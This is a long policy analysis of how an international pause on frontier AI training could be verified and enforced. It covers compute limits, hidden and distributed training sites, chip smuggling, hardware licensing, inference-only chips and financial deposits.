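| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Epoch AI rates an H100 at about twice this speed because it believes most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Using its rating would halve all the times in the table.

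Suppose A can find any site above 10,000 H100-equivalents but nothing smaller. A can't enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP by looking for buildings, because B could finish the run at a hidden site in about three days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take a month, and one of 10^26 would take more than nine months, during which an informer or an unusual purchase might expose the site. At 10^27, a single site of this size hardly matters, because its chips would be obsolete long before the run ended. But if B can hide 100,000 chips, it needs only a month for 10^26 FLOP, and it could also link several hidden sites. The lowest limit that A could enforce mainly by searching is therefore around 10^26 FLOP if B can hide 10,000 chips, and around 10^27 if it can hide 100,000.

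Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set a firm limit on training compute. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25, and the draft US-China treaty at 10^24. The two lower limits can work only if governments first gather nearly all the chips into places they know about.

### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors would not have to search for a chip if they had known its owner and address since manufacture. Tracking chips this way is plausible because only a few companies supply some of the key equipment and parts. ASML is the sole maker of the lithography machines that the chipmaker TSMC depends on. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, and only Carl Zeiss makes their optics. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their high-bandwidth memory, which is made by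 SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could look for unreported chips by comparing the counts from different stages. For example, a factory that received enough memory for a million chips should not report having packaged only 800,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors record each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. Governments would refuse other transfers by default and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. If B is China, some of its chips come from its own factories, which A can't inspect without B's consent. These chips add little for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

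Tracking is much less useful for chips that companies have already sold. Nobody registered where they went, so A has to start from whatever B declares when it joins. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued, a registry of new chips alone would cover about 60 percent of all AI computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. But B could still train just as much with any old chips it had hidden.

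American export controls have already tested how well governments can track chips when buyers try to evade the rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Even the low end of that range would be enough to fill 29 data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

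Much of that estimate depends on a guess about how much of the trade investigators have detected. Known allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch scaled them up by assuming a detection rate between 10 and 80 percent. Other evidence also suggests a large trade. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified only 50 diverted shipments from trade records, worth about $13.4 million, but says this is almost certainly an underestimate.

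In March 2026, American agents arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the alleged use of faked documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. If this happened, counting boxes is not enough, and inspectors need to test that each one contains a working chip. Location checks built into new chips could help. Epoch also points out that it is easier to discover past shipments than to intercept them, since one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. But discovering shipments afterwards could be too late to enforce a pause.

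Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to smuggling under a treaty. China never agreed to the American rules, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Under a treaty, B would have promised to stop such sales, and its police could raid the sellers. But if B's government wanted the chips itself, its police would leave the sellers alone. Smugglers also already have routes that work.

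### The same capability from fewer chips

A hidden data centre becomes more useful over time as algorithms improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Other estimates are about sixfold and 16- to 60-fold. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different developers. A developer that follows the leader can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so it needs much less compute than the leader did.

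Today, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 290 days to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long the site would need to match that model with further progress. The first row assumes progress of 50 percent a year under a strict treaty, a rate Rahman chose after corresponding with the treaty's drafters.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
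|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 193 days | 129 days |
| 3-fold | 96 days | 32 days |
| 6-fold | 48 days | 8 days |
| 16-fold | 18 days | 27 hours |
| 60-fold | 5 days | 2 hours |

The bottom rows are hard to believe for a pause, because there would be no new leading models to copy. But even if progress were only threefold a year, A and B would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25 to keep the same capability out of reach for two years. A would then have a month to find the run instead of nine.

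### One run in many small rooms

B could spread its hidden chips over several buildings. In an ordinary training run, chips constantly exchange updates over links of 400 gigabits per second or more, but a family of methods called DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then all the groups compress their changes and average them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a developer that splits a run over several clusters and a community whose members pool their hardware. A state hiding its chips would more likely split a run over several clusters.

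Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the draft US-China treaty, and looked for a way around the treaty. The treaty would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman simulated a developer that kept every site below that size, linked the sites by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and trained for up to two years.

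| Training run | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column gives the compute that a well-designed run in a single data centre would need for an equally good model. The gap between this figure and the first column widens as runs grow, because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. The 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed above, the same chips in one building would finish in 38 days. Hiding a run this way therefore takes much more compute and time if the run is large, but hardly any more if it is small.

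The simulation is also more reliable for small runs. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The run in the first row uses twice as much compute, and the run in the last row uses about 200 times as much. Rahman also derived the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

Monitoring the internet would not help much. Rahman calculates that each site in a run above 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second, well below what an average American household can download. The developer can also encrypt the traffic and vary its timing. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies instead on collecting chips when the agreement starts, on informers, on inspections at short notice, and on a new limit on memory. The amended treaty would also require registration of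 any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Without that limit, B could fill a site with 50 older A100s, which compute no faster than 16 H100s but have three times as much memory and so can train a larger model. With it, B would need about five times as many sites. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of a 10^25 run by about half, while MIRI says in its earlier summary that the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model nearly doubles.

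Most of these measures work best against the largest runs. A run spread across thousands of sites needs many technicians, any of whom might talk, and evidence found at one site may lead inspectors to the rest. Newer training methods can continue when sites drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. But a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two rooms and a few people. The memory limit doesn't affect it, because 16 H100s have exactly the 1,280 gigabytes allowed. For a run that small, A depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips went. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as moderately effective against a state, and informers as highly effective against private groups but weak against states.

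### How much warning A needs

A's search succeeds only if A can find a violation and act on it within B's breakout time. *AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause to meet that condition, modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. States would agree on which capabilities they consider dangerous, then set the limit low enough that a capable violator would need two to three years to reach them. The margin is wide because the estimate could easily be wrong. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to react.

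They could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or letting each party hold fewer chips. The calculation has to include chips B may be hiding. If the dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP and B has 100,000 hidden H100s, B's breakout time is 290 days, already less than a year. If algorithms improve threefold during the first year of the pause, the breakout time falls to 96 days. In Gan's scenario it shrank because both sides kept installing chips, but better algorithms shorten it even if nobody installs any. It may be shorter still because capable models help researchers build their successors, which is why the essay expects the last stretch to go fastest.

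The essay proposes a limit that can change. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority in charge of the pause could lower the permitted capability and order models above it destroyed. That requires an authority whose orders both sides would accept, and A and B don't have one. They could instead write into the agreement that the limit falls by a factor of three every year unless both agree to change it. This removes the need for such an authority, but the parties would have to rely on one of the disputed estimates of progress. Neither version solves the problem of B keeping a copy of a model it claims to have deleted.

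### Accusing the wrong building

A more sensitive search also produces more false accusations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B has one hidden AI data centre and 1,000 other sites that draw more than 10 megawatts for ordinary reasons. A's analysts always recognise an AI data centre but mistake 2 percent of the other sites for one. They will flag about 21 sites, of which 20 are innocent. If A can then use electricity records to rule out nine in ten of the innocent sites, three sites remain, and A still doesn't know which one is the hidden data centre.

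Chip counts can be just as misleading. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips from its totals. According to its *Changelog*, the error had added around 1 million H100-equivalents to the category for other owners, which is roughly the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for. If A had mistaken those chips for a secret stockpile, it would have accused someone of hiding chips that did not exist.

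Even when the records are accurate, a gap between the number of chips a company imported and the number found at its sites may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 among the alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

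If country A accused country B of hiding a data centre, B would find it difficult to prove otherwise, because inspecting one building can't rule out a data centre in another. A might be unwilling to reveal its evidence if that would expose a spy. B might also refuse to let inspectors into a suspected building because it contains a weapons laboratory. If the suspected training run used 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, A would have at most a month to decide whether to treat that refusal as a violation before the run finished.

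## Chips that stop working without permission

Chips that need A's permission to keep running would strengthen A's position if B refused to open a suspected building where a training run needed another month. Engineers have proposed chips that halt when a licence runs out, chips that check each job against agreed rules, and chips that run finished models but can hardly train new ones.

### A licence measured in clock cycles

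The simplest proposal is offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes it in enough detail for a manufacturer to start work. A regulator writes a small file for each chip, containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator then signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

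When the chip starts, it searches its memory for a licence with its own ID and a number higher than any it has used before. If the signature is genuine, the chip records the number, adds the licence's allowance of clock cycles to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip stops computing until it has another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which lasts just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

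The chip doesn't need a connection to the regulator, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. This makes a licence harder to evade than a kill switch, a command that turns a chip off remotely. The owner could block that command by unplugging a network cable, but a chip that needs a licence would still stop once it had used up its licensed cycles.

The meter counts cycles, though, so it can't distinguish training from inference. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to turn chips on or off. If A and B had agreed to pause training but keep serving customers, A would still have to license the chips and would need another way to find out what they were computing.

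Most of the engineering aims to stop owners from bypassing the meter. An owner might restore an old copy of the chip's memory so that a used licence looks unused, or install firmware from before the licensing rule. A counter made of tiny fuses blocks both, because a burned fuse can't be reset. An owner might also tamper with the wires that carry the clock signal, so Petrie suggests taking several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they differ. A well-equipped laboratory could still attack the chip physically, though Petrie expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Those obstacles are more likely to stop smugglers than a state.

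Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop and could be on chips within a year, including chips already sold. A more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years. Nvidia's product brief suggests that the H100 already has the most important security features, but doesn't list how many spare fuses the chip has.

### Two signatures on every renewal

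Suppose each of the 50,000 H100s in B's declared run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP now needs a new licence every week, signed by both states. (Petrie suggests requiring several regulators' signatures as protection against a stolen key.) On Monday B's operator sends in the 50,000 chip IDs, with attestations that the chips have used up last week's licences. B signs, and A signs after looking at that week's hashes and sensor alarms. The operator loads the files, and the chips keep running when their meters reach zero. A's data centres work the same way, so A also needs B's signature every week.

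The length of the licence determines how fast A can stop the run. The table assumes that A discovers a violation just after signing a licence and that each licence burns one fuse. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, so the last column uses 100.

| Licence length | Computing B can still do | Life of 100 fuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 100 days |
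| 1 week | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 25 years |

A 90-day licence is nearly useless here, because B could complete more than three-quarters of the run before the licence expired. B could also hoard spare licences and use them to keep training after A refuses to issue more. It needs some spares because, under Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence. The attestations are meant to prevent hoarding.

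Suppose the sensors report undeclared training in the fourth week and B won't explain it. A doesn't sign, and the chips stop within a week. Governments often put off responding to a violation because somebody has to defend the decision to respond. Here the run stops if A does nothing. But B can then refuse to sign for A's chips, including the ones that serve A's banks and hospitals. A may well decide that stopping a doubtful training run isn't worth that, so q, the chance that A responds after detection, stays below 1.

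If thieves copy B's private key, they still can't issue a licence, because they lack A's. If B accidentally destroys its only copy, chips in both countries stop as their licences run out. Suppose each state independently has a 1 percent chance a year of having its key copied and, separately, a 1 percent chance of destroying it. Requiring both signatures, rather than relying on a single regulator, cuts the yearly chance of forged licences from 1 percent to 0.01 percent but roughly doubles the chance of a shutdown, to 2 percent. Keeping backup copies of the keys reduces the risk of a shutdown but makes theft more likely.

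Replacing a lost key requires new firmware, because the public keys are part of it, and only the manufacturer can sign new firmware. This is a bigger weakness than the lost key, since a manufacturer under orders from A's government could release a version that accepts A's signature alone. A could then run its chips without B's signature, while B would still need A's. Petrie warns that anyone who steals the manufacturer's key, or bribes an employee with access to it, could make altered firmware look genuine.

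False accusations are probably more common than lost keys, but less serious. If B has obeyed and A's sensors are wrong, B can resume training from its last checkpoint once the dispute is over. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a week of idle chips costs B about $17 million. The two states could agree in advance to use one-day licences during a dispute, so that B can keep working and A can still stop the run quickly. With 100 fuses per chip, they would have 100 days to settle the dispute.

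### Why shared keys create a veto

The chips run while A and B both agree to it and stop when either disagrees. Each state's veto replaces the trusted intermediary, so nobody rules on whether B cheated. The chips stop whether A uses its veto because it found a secret training run, misread a sensor, or wants a trade concession.

If chips instead ran by default until both states signed an order to stop, this would enforce nothing, because B would never sign an order against itself.

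A third key-holder could break the deadlock if any two of three signatures were enough. But if A and B disagree about every serious accusation, the third party decides them all, so A and B again need an intermediary they both trust. Larger groups have a milder form of this problem. If six of nine states must sign and A can count on five allies, B's refusal has no effect.

### Rules inside the chip

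*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the on-off switch with a mechanism that can tell one job from another. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data, sign statements about the work, or block an operation. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. The circuit could also be set to burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. It would have no outside connection, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

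To enforce a limit on training, the processors attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result that records how much computing went into it. When chips combine results, they add up the receipts. The processors would block any operation that took a model's total above the limit. If each of B's 50,000 chips contributes 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the final model's receipt shows 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the processors would let the run finish and report to A only that the total was below the limit.

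During a pause, the rule could forbid large training jobs and allow inference, so enforcing it wouldn't cut off customers. But B could get around the receipts by having a model write millions of solutions, saving them as ordinary text, and later training on that text without the receipts for writing it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that extra compute might enter through supposed training data, and think engineers can probably solve the problem. They are less hopeful about rules that depend on the purpose of a computation. A chip can't detect whether a search for security holes is meant to repair them or exploit them.

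The parties could change the rules by issuing new firmware signed by a few key states or a large majority of members. A chip might stop working unless it had installed an update within, say, the last three months. If the states failed to agree on an update, the chip could instead fall back on a simple, restrictive set of rules. A fallback that allowed small clusters would make a false accusation or a lost key much less damaging than under offline licensing, but B would also lose less by provoking a deadlock.

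David Dalrymple, a co-author who conceived the original idea, had hoped for chips that enforced rules without revealing their location or activity to any authority. Rules built into the chips would also have limited what future rules could require. Petrie and colleagues now think this is infeasible, at least for early versions, because it would take flawless software and enclosures, and nobody could justify that much confidence in a device without long use in the real world. They therefore expect to need occasional inspections, which require a register of who has the chips and where.

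In their model, such an agreement is also stable if a defector has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning isn't worth much more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At these limits, defecting and staying are worth almost the same. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01, against 1 for staying. At the same risk of catastrophe, a government that values victory at three times the status quo would stay only if its chance of winning were below 37 percent.

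### Chips that can hardly train

Licences and rules both depend on keys that somebody has to hold. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would put more of the restriction into the chip's physical design. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which lack some of the operations that training needs. The pause could last about ten years, and the plan assumes that the United States and China would both want a pause if each could confirm that the other was complying.

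Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, add that governments would phase out the old chips once enough new ones were available. Scientists could keep using chips that can train AI for declared research in internationally governed preserves, according to the English version in Mint.

The most restrictive kind of inference-only chip contains a single model. The start-up Taalas, for example, puts a model's weights (its parameters) in read-only memory, as TrendForce (2026) reports. An owner can't retrain that model on the chip, because nobody can change the weights after manufacture. Such a chip usually becomes obsolete when a better model appears, but Eichengreen and his co-authors argue in Mint that a pause would make it a better investment. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), fixed weights don't remove the overhead of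 moving the temporary data that a model produces as it runs. And if somebody found a dangerous flaw in the approved model, the owner couldn't correct the weights and might have to scrap the chip.

Other designs are less restrictive. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes a model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but allows its weights to be replaced. A new model with the same architecture then needs "a training run rather than a new chip". This is attractive commercially, but it is a problem for a pause because the chip would also run a model that B had trained in secret. Holliday says that inference-only chips could accept only approved models. If their weights are replaceable, however, someone has to sign the approvals, so A and B would again have to share keys.

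The reinforcement-learning loophole would remain, because B could write and grade examples on legal inference chips and would need hidden training chips only for the updates. If the inference chips had fixed weights, all the examples would come from the approved model, but if the weights were replaceable, B could keep loading newer versions of its own model.

Fithian thinks a pause would be easier to enforce because cheating would have to be done on a large scale. Training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and he says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. His argument is strong for the first years of a pause but weakens over a decade. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumed for a strict treaty, then after ten years about 1,700 of those chips could train a model as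 capable as Astra in the same time. If it falls threefold a year, two chips would be enough. The lower rate is more believable during a pause, but even at that rate, a few thousand hidden, working chips would matter in year ten. The co-authors themselves warn in Mint that states may not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

Until factories finish switching over, which would take years, the pause also depends on keeping old chips from being used for training. Inspectors would have to use the sensors and recomputation described earlier to check that these chips were doing only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against devoting most technical and political effort to such checks. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is harder but would let some training continue.

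### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a three-part system called a Compute Pause Button. The technical part includes offline licensing, caps on FLOP, limits on how many chips can work together, and locks on where a model may run. The second part traces chips from factory to user, and the third is regulation with penalties. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures and adds kill switches at data centres and inference-only hardware.

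The Button needs all three parts to work. Unlike overlapping detection methods, these parts can't make up for one another's failures. For example, a perfect licensing chip does nothing about an untraced chip that has no licence check. If each part works 90 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three work only 73 percent of the time.

### What manufacturers have built so far

Some of the components are already sold commercially because cloud customers want to keep their data secret. Confidential computing encrypts data while a chip processes it and lets the chip attest to its configuration. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that the versions on AI chips didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers firmware changes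 and retrofits as well as new chips. One option is to turn the network card, which already handles a server's traffic, into a guarantee processor for the whole server.

Location checks are also fairly close to ready for use. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply can't have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key and put it in a different device. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that used response times to estimate which country a chip was in.

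The Chip Security Act, as US Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The episode suggests that Beijing might distrust a treaty under which chips from an American company could be turned off.

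Current American licences apply to sales. A rule of November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, or to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing capacity than about 750 H100s. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Nvidia paused orders in four countries. One source said the pause would last until the US government clarified how to obtain licences. With offline licensing, the same confusion could have shut down data centres that were already running.

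### Who makes the lock

A chip can replace a trusted judge only if both sides trust the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire design, monitoring the factories, and letting each side's experts take random samples apart. As with segments of a training run, a sample of 300 would probably expose tampering with 1 percent of B's chips, if the experts always noticed the change. Smaller frauds might go unnoticed, but B wouldn't gain much from freeing even 500 of 50,000 chips. A mistake in the design itself is more dangerous, because every chip would have it and samples would still match the published documents.

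If A and B are the United States and China, American companies would make most of the best locks. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips and reports that its top AI laboratories still rely on Nvidia for their flagship models. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, which American inspectors would have reason to distrust in turn. Each state could fit its own lock, as in the gateway where each side relies on its own device. Each would trust the lock it built, but could also secretly design it to leak data or fail on command.

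Patching creates a conflict between security and control. Petrie pointed out in a 2024 report that if one signed firmware version has a flaw, owners can exploit it indefinitely on chips that never install the fix. Compulsory updates solve this, but whoever can force a security fix onto a chip can also force a new restriction onto it. If updates need both states' signatures, either state can block an urgent fix. Petrie and colleagues think early versions would best preserve privacy if they had no forced updates and only verified claims, perhaps along with commitments that owners accept voluntarily. But then A would have to respond to violations itself.

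Older chips have no lock unless their owners install one through an update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of warranties and future purchases. A company that wants more chips might comply, but a state with a secret stockpile wouldn't. The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for would all be outside the system. Petrie and colleagues concede that a country with its own chip factories could also leave gradually by making unlocked chips again.

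*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats building international trust in the devices as a separate task from engineering them. That seems right. The hardware can free one country from having to trust another's statements about each training run, but both must first trust the devices' design, the factory that makes them and the inspection programme.

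### Outages, sabotage and pressure

A licensing system gives hostile outsiders a valuable target. A criminal group or a third country that disabled one state's signing computers could stop chips in both countries as their licences ran out. Spare licences would keep the chips running during repairs, but they would also let a cheater keep running chips for just as long. A faulty compulsory update could do similar damage without an attacker. Operators could test updates on a few chips first if the deadline left enough time.

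The key-holders may be a greater risk. In June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the world lost access. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned about a country that could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

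That switch controlled access to two models. A treaty veto over hardware could stop every model on the affected chips, including those a country had trained itself. The more B's economy relied on AI, the more A could demand in return for its weekly signature, and B could do the same to A. Both would probably insist on exempting military chips. A would then need a way to check that B's exempt chips weren't training the forbidden model.

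### Property, trade and liability

A chip that stops working is useless to its owner, and American law doesn't clearly settle whether the government must pay for it. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale. That remark may not cover a data centre's chips, which earn money by running. Buyers who accepted the licence condition at purchase would have a weaker claim to compensation than owners on whom the government imposed it later.

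Trade law raises a separate difficulty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade generally prohibits states from restricting imports or exports through licences, and it requires them to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones. A rule that applied equally to Nvidia and Huawei chips would be easier to defend than one aimed at foreign chips. A state could also invoke the agreement's security exception. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, so a complaint might not produce a final ruling.

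Liability for a wrongful shutdown would be hard to enforce. If A halts the chips of an innocent company in B, the company would naturally sue A's government. But the US Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims based on officials' discretionary decisions. The company might sue the manufacturer instead, but the manufacturer would reply that it had only obeyed the law. The treaty could create a fund that pays compensation whenever a refusal lasts more than a set number of days, whoever was right. The parties would not have to agree on fault, but the fund would also pay B for the time its chips stood idle after a real violation.

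## Deposits, smart contracts and sanctions that return automatically

B may still own chips that have no lock. An automatic penalty can affect B anyway if B deposited something valuable when it signed the agreement, or if old sanctions return unless somebody votes to stop them.

### Promises that wait for other promises

A pause agreement has to attract members before it can penalize them, and a developer that stops alone falls behind. Economists call the usual remedy an assurance contract, in which each party promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites use this rule when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

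Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each value a joint pause at 2 and an open race at 0, while a developer that keeps training as the other four pause gets 3. If the contract binds only when all five sign, a developer loses nothing by signing if someone else refuses, and if the other four have signed, it gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If four signatures are enough, the last developer prefers to stay out and collect 3, so each of the five hopes to be the last. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but lets any one developer block the pause or demand concessions for joining.

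Treaty negotiators face the same choice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years after it opened for signature, it still lacks nine of those ratifications. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed only 55 states that together produced 55 percent of emissions, and it entered into force within a year. But it also let each state choose its own target, so states could join without committing to much.

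In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a refinement in which an organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few others do. A developer that expects the pause to fail would then have a reason to sign. But a sponsor would have to fund the bonus, which would do little to persuade a developer that expects to win the race.

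An assurance contract only gets the pause started. Once all five developers have signed, each can still raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by training in secret.

### A deposit large enough to deter

To make that costly, each party could lodge a deposit that it forfeits if it violates the agreement. The deposit is the penalty L in the earlier condition, (1 − p)G < p × q × L. Suppose the gain G from cheating is $100 billion, the chance p of timely detection is 0.5, and payment is certain, so q is 1. The left side is $50 billion and the right side is half the deposit, so the deposit must exceed $100 billion. If the money could otherwise earn 8 percent a year, tying up $100 billion costs $8 billion a year.

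| Chance of timely detection | Smallest deposit | Yearly cost at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| 80% | $25 billion | $2 billion |
| 95% | $5.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 99% | $1 billion | $0.08 billion |

Interest on the deposit would lower these costs. At 4 percent, the first row would cost $4 billion a year.

False alarms push the figures up again. Let a be the chance that a party which obeyed forfeits its deposit by mistake. Obeying now costs a × L on average, so cheating doesn't pay when

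(1 − p)G < (p − a)L.

With a = 0.1, the deposit in the first row rises from $100 billion to $125 billion, and an honest party would lose $12.5 billion of it on average. If a is as high as p, no deposit deters cheating, because an honest party is as likely to lose the deposit as a cheater is.

Hardly any developer could post a $100 billion deposit. Even Alphabet, Google's parent company, held only about $96 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2024. Others would have to borrow the money or pledge their own shares. Pledged shares have the advantage of becoming more valuable if cheating succeeds, so the penalty grows with the gain, but someone must be able to seize the shares for the penalty to work.

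A large state could afford the deposit, as China's foreign reserves exceed $3 trillion, but choosing who holds it would be harder. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and even Switzerland took part. Beijing would hardly leave $100 billion in a New York bank after that, and Washington wouldn't leave it in Shanghai. The deposit would need an intermediary that both governments trusted, at least with payments, and it seems unlikely that either would agree to one. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to take everything would also forfeit any sum.

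The agreement also has to name a recipient for forfeited deposits. If A would receive B's $100 billion deposit, A has a financial motive to accuse B. Giving the money to a charity or destroying it removes that motive, although A might still want its rival to lose $100 billion.

### Replacing the bank with a program

A smart contract could hold the deposit without a bank. It is a program on a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it releases money when stated conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, described a car that returns control to the lender when the borrower stops paying. He added that the program should not do this while the car is speeding down a motorway.

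Automatic forfeiture already works on Ethereum, a large public ledger run by operators who each deposit at least 32 ether, the ledger's currency. If an operator signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, the software destroys part of that operator's deposit. Nobody has to rule on the facts, because signing both versions is itself the violation and any computer can check the signatures.

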